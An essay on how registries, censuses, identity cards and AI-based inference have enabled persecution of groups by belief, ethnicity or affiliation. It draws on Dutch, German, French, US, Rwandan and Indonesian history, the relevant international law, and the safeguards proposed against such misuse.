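# Preventing AI-Enabled Targeting of People by Belief or Affiliation

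## What it means to target people by belief or affiliation

Targeting by affiliation means singling people out for harm because they belong, or are thought to belong, to a group defined by belief, politics, religion or ethnicity. The harm can be a killing, a prison term, a lost job or a refused visa. Governments have often relied on registries, which are systematic records of named individuals, such as population registers, census files, payrolls and membership lists. Wartime registries are the best-known cases, and *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) examines the wider role of population data systems in human rights abuses. Artificial intelligence adds attribute inference, which estimates a trait a person has never disclosed from other data about them, and biometric identification, which establishes who someone is by comparing their face or another bodily feature with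 a database of known people. A government with both may no longer need a file that records membership.

The word "because" in the definition means the harm must result from the membership. A Methodist imprisoned for theft has not been targeted, unless the court would have let a Catholic off. The clause about what somebody thinks covers mistakes about membership. If soldiers shoot a man because they think he belongs to a party he never joined, they have still targeted him.

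### Four steps

Anyone who targets people by belief or affiliation has to decide who counts as a member of the group, identify members by name, locate them, and act against them. A case from occupied Ukraine shows what each step requires.

On 9 May 2022, Oleksii Polukhin, 22, was walking through Kherson when he came to a Russian checkpoint. He usually kept track of the checkpoints to avoid them, but this one was new. The soldiers searched his phone and papers and found that he was in several LGBTQI+ Telegram channels and ran one of them. They made him strip, beat him, and held him for 64 days (Hathaway and Kiernan, 2026, *Queering the Crime of Persecution*).

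A crude rule was enough to decide who counted as a target, with certain Telegram channels treated as proof. Polukhin's phone and papers identified him on the spot as someone who met that rule. Locating him took almost no effort, since he walked up to the soldiers. Acting against him required armed men and a detention centre. The guards also interrogated him about other LGBTQI+ Ukrainians and their organisations, so his detention became a way to identify more people to target.

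Polukhin's case is borderline under the definition because sexual orientation is not a belief, political position, religion or ethnicity, although he was also an activist. Hathaway and Kiernan tell his story because they doubt that courts would recognise it as persecution. The targeting would have worked the same way if the channels had belonged to a political party.

The order of the steps can change. A secret police force with a membership list has the names and must find the addresses. At a checkpoint, border or visa desk, the person is already present, and the officer needs only to determine their belief or affiliation. Some systems identify and locate people together. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes AI-assisted surveillance in China that cross-references camera footage with digital behaviour to identify and locate Uyghurs whose behaviour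 the government regards as unusual.

Separating the steps matters for prevention because a safeguard usually works on only one or two of them. Leaving religion out of a population register makes believers harder to identify, but it doesn't make it harder for the police to find and arrest people whose names they already have.

### How often the label is wrong

An inferred label is a guess. Suppose that 20 of a town's 1,000 residents secretly belong to a banned party. The base rate, the share of a population that belongs to the group, is 2%. A police program flags 50 people, 15 of whom are members. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Its recall, the share of members it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

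The program has made 40 mistakes in all: it flagged 35 people wrongly and missed five members. Its developer could therefore advertise it, truthfully, as 96% accurate. Yet seven in ten of the people on the police's list have nothing to do with the party. (A program that flagged nobody at all would be 98% accurate.)

The low base rate causes the low precision. In a town where 500 of the 1,000 residents are members, a program with the same error rates would still catch 75% of members and wrongly flag about 3.6% of everyone else. It would flag 375 members and about 18 others, so its precision would rise to roughly 95%. A precision figure from a test with equal numbers of members and non-members is therefore a poor guide to how the same program would perform in a search for a small minority.

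How reassuring low precision is depends on who is searching. A court that requires proof cannot rely on a list that is wrong seven times in ten, but a regime can still use it if it is willing to detain 50 people to catch 15 opponents.

### Three things that resemble it

Targeting people by affiliation means starting from a group and looking for its members, rather than starting from an act, such as a burglary, and looking for whoever did it. A rough test is whether the person would still have been harmed if he had not been a member, or had not looked like one. France's highest court reasoned similarly in the case against the Nazi officer Klaus Barbie, holding that persecution seeks "to make a collective victim through an individual victim", as quoted by Hathaway and Kiernan.

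Prediction blurs the line between targeting people for their conduct and targeting them for their beliefs or affiliations. Harrison and Wisniak describe systems that build risk scores from behaviour, social ties, speech and shopping habits, so that people fall under suspicion because of what a program predicts about them. Having activists as friends or relatives may be enough to raise suspicion. Closer surveillance then yields more data about the person, which seems to confirm the score. Harrison and Wisniak do not show how common this is. They call their paper exploratory, and its passage on risk scores documents no particular case.

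The test is also hard to apply where a state has made expression a crime. Egypt reportedly used an AI system to scan six services, including Facebook and WhatsApp, for 26 categories of topic, from defamation of religion to calls for protest (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026, *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*). Posting a call to protest is an act, but it is also very strong evidence of the person's political allegiance.

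Political advertising shares three of the four steps of targeting people by belief or affiliation. A campaign that wants to reach its likely voters decides who counts as one, identifies them by name and finds their addresses. The difference is that the campaign then uses the list to send leaflets, but a persecutor could use the same list without changing it. Using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for is called repurposing, and it is the main reason harmless files matter here.

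Group statistics do not name individuals. Knowing that 12% of a district belongs to a minority does not show which residents belong to it. This protection weakens as the groups get smaller. If a table shows that everyone in a hamlet shares one faith, anyone who reads it knows the faith of every resident and where to find them.

### The concepts in international law

The gravest forms of targeting fall under persecution, which is a crime against humanity. The Nuremberg Charter of 1945 first listed it, on political, racial or religious grounds. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), adds national, ethnic, cultural and gender grounds, and any others that international law universally recognises as impermissible. A prosecutor must show that the perpetrator severely deprived people of fundamental rights because of a group's identity on one of those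 grounds. The conduct must also be connected to another crime within the Court's jurisdiction, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment, and be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The perpetrator must have known or intended that it was part of such an attack.

Like the definition above, the law covers people targeted by mistake. Under the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy on the Crime of Gender Persecution* (2022), it is enough that the perpetrator perceives someone, rightly or wrongly, as a member or affiliate of the group. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had reasoned that the perpetrator defines the victim group and the victims have no influence over it. That tribunal also allowed charges of persecution against "non-Serbs", a group whose members are defined only by not being Serbs. The ICC applied the same idea to politics in July 2025,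 when its warrants for two Taliban leaders included persecution on political grounds of people "perceived as" allies of girls and women, as AP reported in *ICC issues arrest warrants for Taliban leaders* (2025). So in the imaginary town, the 35 people the program flagged by mistake could be victims of persecution just as the 15 members could.

Because the Statute requires persecution to be connected with another crime, a government that only compiles a list of dissidents, and has not yet imprisoned or killed anyone on it, has probably not committed persecution, even though the ICC prosecutor's office counts privacy among the fundamental rights at stake. A separate treaty on crimes against humanity, which governments are now preparing, could drop this requirement. There were proposals to delete it at their first session, in January 2026, according to Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity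 Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026). But the negotiating conference does not begin until 2028, and several states that support the treaty are reluctant to amend the draft.

Genocide is a narrower crime than persecution. The 1948 Genocide Convention covers only acts intended to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Its drafters first voted to include political groups, by 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions, but later deliberately left them out. Eastern European and some Latin American states objected that political groups were less stable than the others, and critics added that including them would hamper states in dealing with subversive movements at home. The United States, which had been the main supporter of inclusion, changed course, arguing that many states would otherwise reject the convention, and the committee removed political groups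 by 22 votes to 6 with 12 abstentions. So a government that sets out to kill every member of an opposition party may commit persecution and other crimes against humanity, but on the Convention's wording it does not commit genocide. The ICC's elements of genocide also require that the victims actually belonged to the group, whereas for persecution it is enough that the perpetrator believed they did.

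Both crimes concern harm that has already begun. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) sets the rules that bind states before then. Article 18 covers freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state may limit how people manifest a religion, for public safety for instance, but it may not limit the holding of a belief, and it may not suspend the article even in an emergency. Article 22 covers freedom of association, including trade unions. States may restrict this freedom if the restrictions have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security or public order. Other articles cover privacy, the secret ballot and equal protection against discrimination, including on the ground of political opinion.

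The covenant also protects political affiliation a little less than religion. In an officially proclaimed emergency, states may suspend the articles on expression, assembly and association as far as the situation strictly requires. In doing so, they may not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin, but this list does not include political opinion.

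### Hard cases

A political party that keeps a file of its own voters is not targeting them, because it means them no harm. It is exercising the freedom of association that article 22 guarantees. But the file lists the voters' political affiliation and addresses, so anyone who seizes the party's servers gets most of what they would need to persecute them.

Membership of a banned armed group is a harder case. Read literally, the definition covers it, because the state is punishing people for belonging to a group, usually one with a political or religious cause. The best reply is probably that violence defines such a group and that joining it is an act. Article 22 leaves room for such a ban. But the reply holds only if the state proves that each accused person joined. Police who treat shared ethnicity, a place of worship or sympathy with the group's aims as membership are targeting people by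 affiliation under cover of the ban. The reply also assumes that the banned group is in fact violent. If a government declares a peaceful opposition party a terrorist organisation, enforcing the ban will look like ordinary law enforcement, and only the party's actual record can show otherwise.

John Catt, a British peace campaigner since 1948, began in 2005 to join demonstrations organised by a violent protest group. He had no convictions, and the risk that he would turn violent was remote, but the police held data about him on what people called the "Extremism database". In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life because the police could not justify keeping the data. The court did not object to the monitoring itself, and it accepted that the police had an obvious role at protests by groups with a known record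 of violence, as the law firm Bindmans notes in its summary.

The judges' reasons bear directly on how authorities decide who belongs to a group. The police had used several definitions of "domestic extremism", and the judges found "significant ambiguity" in the criteria for collecting data, according to a passage quoted in *Catt v the United Kingdom* by the campaign group Privacy International. No rule limited how long the police could keep the entries, although data that reveal political opinions call for heightened protection. The government argued that deleting them would be burdensome. The legal database IRIS Merlin reports that the judges rejected this argument because it would let authorities defeat the protection of private life by building a database that they could not easily review or edit. The case concerned a file rather than a punishment, so it counts as targeting by affiliation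 only if the chilling effect on protest, which the judges thought the retention must have had, counts as harm. But a less restrained police force could have used the vague definitions and the file on Catt to begin targeting him.

A census question on religion produces group statistics, at least in the published tables. According to *General comment No. 22*, the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, nobody can be compelled to reveal adherence to a religion or belief. That seems to rule out a question with a penalty for silence but allow a voluntary one. Yet a voluntary answer can be just as useful to a persecutor as a forced one. Data protection law in the EU and the US bears on part of this, but in practice the risk depends on whether the census office destroys the link between names and answers once it has finished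 counting. If it doesn't, it holds a registry of believers, and the people who answered have no control over which government will inherit it.

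## How registries were used to find and persecute groups, 1933 to 1994

What a government can do with an inherited or seized registry depends on how detailed the records are. Seltzer and Anderson based the classification in their 2001 survey on this level of detail. They list ten cases in which officials used population data in a major human rights abuse, or tried to set up a data system that would very probably have served one. Six belong to the Holocaust. The other four are the expulsion of American Indians from their lands in the nineteenth century, forced migration under Stalin, the internment of Japanese Americans and the Rwandan genocide. The survey covers censuses, sample surveys and administrative registers that record people's current addresses. Seltzer and Anderson include registers because the statistical office set them up or modernised them in many countries, though some statisticians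 would exclude them as mere paperwork.

Persecutors drew on four types of resources from registries and censuses. Microdata are records that give individuals' names or addresses and mark them as members of the targeted group. Mesodata are counts for areas as small as a village or city block, which soldiers can use to plan an operation. Macrodata are counts for provinces or whole cities, which are useful for propaganda and general planning but seldom help locate individuals. The fourth type is the statistical office's staff and expertise. A regime can change which of these it uses. Soviet officials used census records to pick out minorities for forced migration, but by the 1937 census Stalin apparently got names from other systems and used the census mainly to judge how the policies were working.

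### The Dutch population register

The Netherlands had kept population registers since 1850. In the early ones, local officials recorded each resident's religion, occupation and date of birth, according to the International Institute of Social History's *HSN Data Sources*. In the late 1930s the government replaced the old family sheets with a card for each person. H. W. Methorst, who headed the national statistical office, and Jacob Lentz, the inspector of the registers, argued in a German statistical journal that a census records people only at set moments, whereas a register shows where they have moved and where they live now (*The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, 1936). They described the register as a collection of "paper people", from which the authorities could learn whatever they wished to know about the real ones. Methorst hoped it would bring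 simpler town administration and better social research.

Germany gained access to Dutch records by occupying the Netherlands in May 1940 and keeping Dutch officials in their jobs. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone wholly or partly "of Jewish blood" to register, including anyone with a single Jewish grandparent. Municipal offices collected the declarations and sent lists to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague, according to the Arolsen Archives' *Index card from the Jewish Council card file in Amsterdam*. Officials could check the declarations against the records, which gave the religion of a person's grandparents. As a result, thousands of people who belonged to no religion were classed as Jews.

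Lentz (1941) wrote to mayors and municipal commissioners on 21 August to press them for the missing notification forms, without which he could not tell how many people in each place had to register. Six days later, the central register held 160,820 entries: 140,552 people classed as Jews, 14,549 as half-Jews and 5,719 as quarter-Jews. Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, reported these figures and asked the administration, the police and the courts to use the register in all relevant cases. He praised it for including official rulings on doubtful cases as well as people's own declarations. He also pointed out that it was closely tied to the ordinary population register, so it would quickly be updated when someone moved house.

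Turning such a register into lists took little more than sorting. The Central Office for Jewish Emigration, a German bureau in Amsterdam, organised the deportations and worked with Lentz's inspectorate on a "register of Jews". One surviving list arranges people by town and then surname. It gives each person's address, profession, number of children and "degree of Jewishness", according to Oorlogsbronnen, a Dutch portal for wartime archives.

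Amsterdam also supplied mesodata. In January 1941 the German commissioner for the city demanded an inventory of where Jews lived, and twenty officials had a first overview ready within ten days. Design Museum Den Bosch's *Each dot = ten Jews* describes how city staff later placed dots by hand on a street map, one for every ten Jews. The Germans wanted the map for their discussions about a ghetto, which they never established. The Anne Frank House's *The Amsterdam municipality maps out where the Jews live* calls the work "unambiguous official collaboration" because the city's own staff did it.

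Lentz also designed an identity card. Identity papers had been optional in the Netherlands before the war, according to the Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. From April 1941 everyone aged 15 or over had to have his card, and from January 1942 they had to carry it at all times. It bore a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials stamped a large J on the cards of Jews. Special ink, glue and watermarked paper made the card hard to copy, but the number was the main obstacle to forgery. Police could expose even a nearly perfect forgery by checking its number against the local or national register, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*.

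Officials used registries to find people before they used cards. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in 1884, US officials made each man wear a brass tag. Its shape showed his tribe, a letter showed his band, and a number matched his entry in a book. Seltzer and Anderson quote the memoir of an officer who was looking for deer poachers. He walked along a line of men, read their tags and picked out the ones he wanted.

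Deportations from the Netherlands began in mid-July 1942. According to the archive's notes on Lentz's letter, the SS used the registration records, the identity cards and maps of where Jews lived to compile its transport lists. People received a summons for "labour assignment". The Jewish Council, which the occupiers had set up to represent and administer the Jewish population, saw the names only a day before people had to report. It could strike off those it considered indispensable, but that protection was temporary. In all, the Germans deported about 107,000 people, most of them to Auschwitz-Birkenau and Sobibor, and about three-quarters of Dutch Jews died. It is harder to establish how much the register contributed to that toll.

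Lentz does not seem to have acted out of hatred. A writer for DataEthics describes him as neither an antisemite nor a confirmed sympathiser with the occupier, and EHRI's catalogue entry for a 1943 file, *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz*, shows that he asked to resign and was refused. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that in the twentieth-century cases studied so far, officials helped more out of career opportunism and professional zeal than out of ideology, patriotism or fear. Keeping fanatics away from the data may therefore not be enough to prevent abuse.

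### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

One Dutch resistance organisation alone produced about 80,000 false identity cards, but a policeman could expose a false card by checking its number against the population register. A group around the artist Willem Arondéus therefore decided to destroy the Amsterdam register, which held data on more than 70,000 Jews and could also help the Germans find forced labourers and members of the resistance.

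On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine men, six of them in police uniform, went to Amsterdam's population registry. They told the guard they had come to search for suspicious people, then disarmed the guards, sedated them and laid them in the grounds of the neighbouring zoo. They emptied the filing cabinets, poured benzene over the papers and set off explosives. Sympathisers in the fire brigade deliberately arrived late and used far more water than they needed, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*.

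The fire at Amsterdam's population register destroyed only about 15% of the records, because tightly packed cards do not burn well. Water ruined a few thousand more documents. The central register of Jews was in The Hague, so the fire did not affect it, and deportations had already been under way for eight months. The confusion afterwards may have helped more than the fire itself. The Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* reports that officials in contact with the resistance used the confusion to insert false entries. A forged identity card could pass a check if the register had a matching entry, which the printers of false cards could not supply.

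A member of the Dutch Nazi party heard a colleague mention some names from the group and received 6,500 guilders for passing them on. The Germans soon arrested 21 people and shot twelve of them, including Arondéus, in early July.

### German censuses and punch cards

The German state already owned the records. Within months of Hitler coming to power in 1933, Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, won the contract to process a national census that recorded religion. Clerks punched each answer as a hole at a fixed place on a card, and a machine sorted and counted the cards by the position of the holes. A photograph from the census office shows a board instructing staff to mark Jews with the number 3. The 1939 census also recorded "race", following the Nuremberg Laws, which defined Jews by their grandparents.

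Sources disagree about how much punch-card machines helped the Nazis find people. The journalist Timandra Harkness, drawing on Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust*, treats punch cards as central to the regime. She describes record offices in the concentration camps, some with their own machines. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* rejects the idea that the Nazis relied on modern technology to locate and identify their victims. Census tabulations could show how many Jews lived in a given city. From 1942, the headquarters of the camp system used the machines to manage prisoners, for instance to find which camps held tailors.

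The museum has the better case on how the Germans found people. About three-quarters of the six million Jews who died lived in Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union. The Germans would not have found punch-card machines in the less developed parts of eastern Europe, and many Jews there lived in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to locate. This fits Harkness's own account of the camps, in which people murdered on arrival never entered the punch-card system.

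The Germans and their collaborators compiled lists of Jews from paper records, including the membership records of Jewish communities, tax files and police registries, and they used parish registers to find converts. They also made people identify themselves. From 1933 government employees had to document their descent. In August 1938 the government ordered Jews whose first names were not recognisably Jewish to add Israel or Sara, and that October it confiscated their passports and began stamping new ones with a J. From September 1941 Jews over the age of six had to wear a yellow star, and systematic deportations from Germany began the next month. With the star, the police hardly needed files to identify Jews in the street, but they still needed addresses, which neighbours often supplied.

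### René Carmille's obstruction in France

René Carmille, a French army comptroller, firmly believed in punch cards. After France's defeat in 1940, he took charge of a new statistical service for the Vichy regime, the French government that collaborated with Germany. The service gave each person a 13-digit number and in July 1941 surveyed the occupations of working-age people in the unoccupied zone. Question 11 asked whether the person was "of the Jewish race". Carmille was also secretly compiling a file of former soldiers so that France could raise an army again.

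That summer Vichy separately ordered all Jews to register with the local authorities. Carmille offered to process the results by machine, and the forms, about 140,000 of them, began to reach his service in 1942. The register of individuals that the Germans wanted was still unfinished at the beginning of 1944, and it never appeared. The Gestapo arrested Carmille that February. Klaus Barbie tortured him for two days, but Carmille gave nothing away. He died in Dachau in January 1945.

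Writers disagree about what Carmille intended. La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), the alumni magazine of his engineering school, presents his acceptance of question 11 and his promises to Vichy's commissioner for Jewish affairs as a decoy. Seltzer and Anderson instead group him with the statisticians who took advantage of the occupation to propose large new data collections, which put vulnerable people at further risk.

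The outcome supports Carmille's defenders. Nobody has found any tabulation of question 11, and three years of processing the Jewish registration produced only one table of anonymous totals. The popular story that he rigged the machines so that they could never punch column 11 is hearsay. But his service's numbers made the new French identity card harder to forge, and in August 1943 Jews in the Paris area were among the first to receive it, embossed with the word "Juif". The obstruction also affected only one source of names. When French police arrested 13,152 Jews in and around Paris in the July 1942 round-up, they mainly used their own card file of foreign Jews.

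### The US census and Japanese Americans

The United States had no population register, but the 1940 census asked about race, and the answers were confidential by law. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau published the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the military counts by census tract, a small neighbourhood unit, and it later provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with their removal. The bureau had supplied expertise and small-area data, which Seltzer and Anderson's survey calls mesodata, but no names. The government later interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry.

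Congress then removed the legal bar on sharing names through the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which allowed the bureau to pass census data to other agencies "for use in connection with the conduct of war". The Los Angeles Times (2007), citing later research by Seltzer and Anderson, reported that the bureau had helped to lobby for the act. Before the bill reached Congress, J. C. Capt, the bureau's director, had indicated that he was willing to let defence authorities check confidential information on individual Japanese Americans. The provision expired in 1947.

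For decades the official position was that the Census Bureau had released no names. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* (Okamura, 1981) quotes a statement that the act had suspended confidentiality but that there was "no evidence" of anyone releasing identifiable information because of it. In 2000 the bureau apologised for sharing aggregate data, according to the History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson found proof that it had also released names. The bureau had no record of the disclosure, and the documents turned up in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, according to HeraldNet.

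Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that on 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, because the Secret Service was investigating threats against President Roosevelt. The bureau answered within seven days, according to Fordham University, and its list named 76 people, according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*. One man reported to have talked of killing Roosevelt was already in a mental hospital. The investigation had begun with an alleged threat, but almost everyone on the list must have been there only because of their ancestry.

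The Census Bureau gave names to the Secret Service more than a year after it had helped with the West Coast removal, and the people named lived on the other side of the country. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* (2016) conflates the two episodes, as though those names had been used in the round-up. Separating them shows two limits of confidentiality rules. Rules that protected only names did not protect families on the West Coast, because block counts were enough to plan the removal of everyone of Japanese ancestry. And when an agency did want names, the rules no longer applied. Seltzer and Anderson treat the speed of the bureau's reply as a sign that it had handled such requests before, which is plausible but inferred from one case. Their research did find that the bureau had also given the FBI information about other people from the 1940 census.

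### Rwanda's identity cards

In Rwanda, official records helped to create the groups. "Hutu" and "Tutsi" had been loose categories until the 1930s, when the Belgian colonial administration used a population register to fix people's identities as one or the other. The Belgians did this mainly to favour the Tutsi, on pseudoscientific racial grounds. In 1933 they introduced identity cards that stated the bearer's group. They switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, and Rwanda became independent in 1962, but the register and cards were still in use when the genocide began in April 1994.

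In Rwanda, the government whose officials organised the killing already ran the population register, so nobody had to seize it. Each commune, the local unit of administration, compiled an annual list of its population by ethnicity. Every month it also listed individual births, deaths, marriages and moves by ethnicity, and reported how many members of each group lived in the area. It sent all of this to the prefecture and the capital, so the organisers had population totals, local counts and names from one source. Seltzer and Anderson report that the organisers used the register to plan the killings and to help carry them out, though as of 2001 its exact role had not been described in detail.

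At roadblocks, soldiers and militiamen could read a stranger's group off the identity card, and they killed many people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. The killers murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. The card had no special ink or central number check like those in Lentz's design, but the killers didn't need these features because people had been carrying cards that listed their group since long before anyone planned a genocide.

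### Indonesia's lists of Communists

In Indonesia the targeted group was a political party, unlike the ethnic and religious groups in the cases so far. After a failed coup on 30 September 1965, the army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, which was legal and claimed around three million members. Over the following months soldiers and civilian militias killed people they took to be Communists. Historians commonly estimate that half a million or more died.

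In 1990 the American journalist Kathy Kadane reported that US embassy staff in Jakarta had compiled lists of up to 5,000 Communists, from national leaders to local organisers, and passed them to the Indonesian army. Robert Martens, the diplomat who had drawn up the lists, replied that he had taken the names from the Communist press, where anyone could have read them. The party had been legal and had little reason to hide its officials. A 1966 embassy report, which the State Department later published, confirms that the Indonesian authorities received lists and were apparently using them.

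Even if the army had killed everyone on the embassy's lists, those people would have been about 1 percent of the dead. Soldiers and militias must have identified most victims without the lists, and they used local knowledge and denunciations to do so. This was closer to how the Germans found Jews in much of eastern Europe than to how they used the Dutch register.

### Five safeguards

Seltzer and Anderson propose five kinds of safeguard but do not claim that any of them is absolute. A safeguard makes misuse more expensive or more politically damaging. A government that lacks the data may still persecute a group, but probably less efficiently, so that some people escape.

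The most radical safeguard is not to record the sensitive trait. Shortly after the war the Dutch removed religion from the census and the population register, and a French law of 1978 restricted computer storage of data on racial origin, opinions and trade union membership. But nobody can know in advance which trait a persecutor will care about, and regimes have sometimes targeted city dwellers or the educated. Some minorities also want the state to count them because they need the figures to prove discrimination.

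Methodological safeguards allow a sensitive question to be asked while making the answers less useful for finding people. A sample survey cannot produce a list of a group's members, because it misses most of them. Statisticians can also swap answers between records or merge categories and areas into larger ones, though this makes the data somewhat less useful for honest research. If the Census Bureau had followed a rule against releasing counts for single city blocks, the army would not have received the most useful data the bureau gave it in 1942.

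Organisational safeguards divide control over the data. One survey kept its answers and its respondents' identities in separate files, and stored the file linking them in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. The Dutch now deliberately keep their population register decentralised, but their history suggests this is weak protection against an occupier. In 1941 the municipalities held the records, and the Germans ordered them to send lists to The Hague.

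Legal safeguards work well in normal times but fail in the crises when people most need them. The United States set aside census confidentiality in both world wars, and an occupying power can ignore a country's laws altogether. Ethical codes are the remaining safeguard. They remind statisticians of their duties and give them something to rally around when the law fails. Seltzer and Anderson add that statistical offices should be open about what their predecessors did. By 2001, the French, German and Norwegian offices had commissioned or published studies of their wartime role, but the only review by a Dutch government statistician had preliminarily found the central statistical office blameless.

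All five safeguards apply to the people who run official statistics, but some of the lists that killers used came from other sources. In Sri Lanka in 1983, rioters apparently used voting and tax records to find the homes and businesses of Tamils. Seltzer and Anderson left that case out of their ten because it involved a different type of data system. The Jewish communities' membership lists and the Indonesian party newspapers were also outside official statistics, so no rule for census offices would have restricted access to them.

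## Did the registries make the difference?

People often use this history to argue that governments and companies should collect and hold less sensitive data today. The argument needs four premises: officials kept records for harmless purposes, such as running a town; persecutors then used those records to find people; fewer people would have been harmed without the records; and a future persecutor could use today's data in the same way. The claim that fewer people would have been harmed is the hardest to test, because it concerns something that never happened.

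### Harmless records, harmful use

The Dutch population register began as a harmless record that persecutors later used. German registers fit this pattern less well. Frohman (2020) argues in *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945* that they began with a security function and never fully lost it, even after civilian officials came to depend on the data.

In western Europe the persecutors also made new records. Between 1940 and 1942 the authorities in France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway ordered Jews to declare themselves. France had not counted people by religion since 1872, so nobody knew how many Jews lived there. According to Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, the Germans in the Netherlands first planned to extract a list from the municipal registers, without the cooperation of Jews. Lentz talked them out of it. The cards showed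 only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, and working out how many Jewish grandparents each person had would have taken years. So the Germans made people fill in forms instead.

The old register still mattered. Very few people refused to fill in the form, partly because many assumed that officials could find the same facts in government or congregation files. Municipal clerks also recorded every change of address, while the addresses on the 1941 forms went out of date. In May and June 1942, mayors in most of the country received orders to send the Central Office for Jewish Emigration five copies of an alphabetical list of Jewish residents with their exact addresses. The lists were due before 15 July, the day the first train left Westerbork, the Dutch transit camp.

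### Three countries, three death rates

Historians most often cite a comparison of three countries that Germany invaded on the same day in May 1940. The figures below come from *The Netherlands*, an essay by Griffioen and Zeller for the Anne Frank House. Other historians put the Belgian rate at 40%.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
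| Deaths | 104,000 (74%) | over 25,000 (38%) | about 80,000 (25%) |
| Occupation regime | civilian, with strong SS influence | military | military in the north, Vichy government in the south |
| Share of deportees whom local police arrested | one in four | one in six | two in three |

If Jews in the Netherlands had died at the same rate as Jews in Belgium, about 51,000 more would have survived. The historian J. C. H. Blom attributed much of the Germans' success to the thoroughness of Dutch officials, and above all to nearly complete registration and identity cards that were hard to forge. But Belgium and France registered Jews too, so the comparison is between better and worse registers and can't show what would have happened without any.

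Historians also disagree about how much worse the Belgian and French registers were. A commentary published with Wimmer's 1941 figures calls Belgian registration far less systematic. But Tammes found that all Belgian municipalities took part, and that Antwerp hired forty temporary staff who copied changes of address into its register of Jews every day. The French form asked only married people for an address, and typing errors spoiled some entries in the provinces. Tammes doubts that flaws of this size explain much of the difference in deaths.

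Griffioen and Zeller start instead with who was in charge. In the Netherlands the German police ran the deportations almost alone, which let them use deception on a large scale. They issued tens of thousands of provisional exemptions and later cancelled them one by one. They left Jewish labour camps alone for months, so the men there thought they were safe, and in October 1942 seized the men and their families together, more than 12,000 people. In Belgium the police relied on violent raids, and the Jews who remained fled their homes, after which even a perfect register of addresses was of little use. By December 1942 the head of the military administration reported to Berlin that they were in hiding and that further transports would be very difficult.

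Police cooperation cannot explain the ranking by itself, since French police made the largest share of the arrests and France had the lowest death rate. But it may partly explain the timing, because the Germans depended on the French government, which could slow them down. From October 1942 it refused to continue mass arrests, mainly after protests from the churches.

Chances of escape also differed. The Netherlands was crowded and had few forests, and it bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Griffioen and Zeller give geography less weight, because several hundred thousand Dutch men later managed to hide from forced labour. They stress that Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when most of the Jews who would die had already been deported. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*,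 replies that at least 28,000 Jews went into hiding and that many did so from the first deportations in July 1942.

Griffioen and Zeller do not name registration as a cause in this essay, although Tammes reports that their doctoral thesis treated it as an important factor. The comparison covers three countries and has at least four possible explanations, several of which predict the same pattern, so even careful analysis of the figures cannot separate them.

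### Places without registers

Tammes therefore widened the comparison to 21 countries and territories that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. He tested whether the Germans needed to register Jews in order to deport and murder them, an idea he took from the historians Luebke and Milton, or whether registration merely helped.

The killers did not need registration to murder most of the Jews in a place. Four places had no registration at all, and in three of them between 90% and 100% of Jews died. In the fourth, Denmark, more than 90% survived. Where Jews were registered before deportation, death rates ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian occupation. Tammes fitted a line through all the cases, which gives a death rate of about 59% where registration came first, 70% where it came late or covered only part of the territory, and 81% where it never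 happened. A slope that steep would turn up by chance about one time in five, so it doesn't show that registers protected anyone.

In the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, German units and local helpers shot most of the more than two million Jewish victims in or near their home towns. Killings in Riga began in July 1941, but the authorities registered the city's Jews only in September, to put them in a ghetto. Tammes presumes that local nationalists and policemen had told the killers whom to take. A survivor from Kavala recalled that registration there was unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish.

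The idea that registration helped, without being decisive, is more plausible than Tammes allows. He found no significant effect, but eastern and western Europe also differed in many other ways. In the east, Jews more often lived close together, antisemitism was generally stronger, and the Germans killed people near where they lived. Comparing Latvia with Bulgaria does little to show how much difference the Dutch register made.

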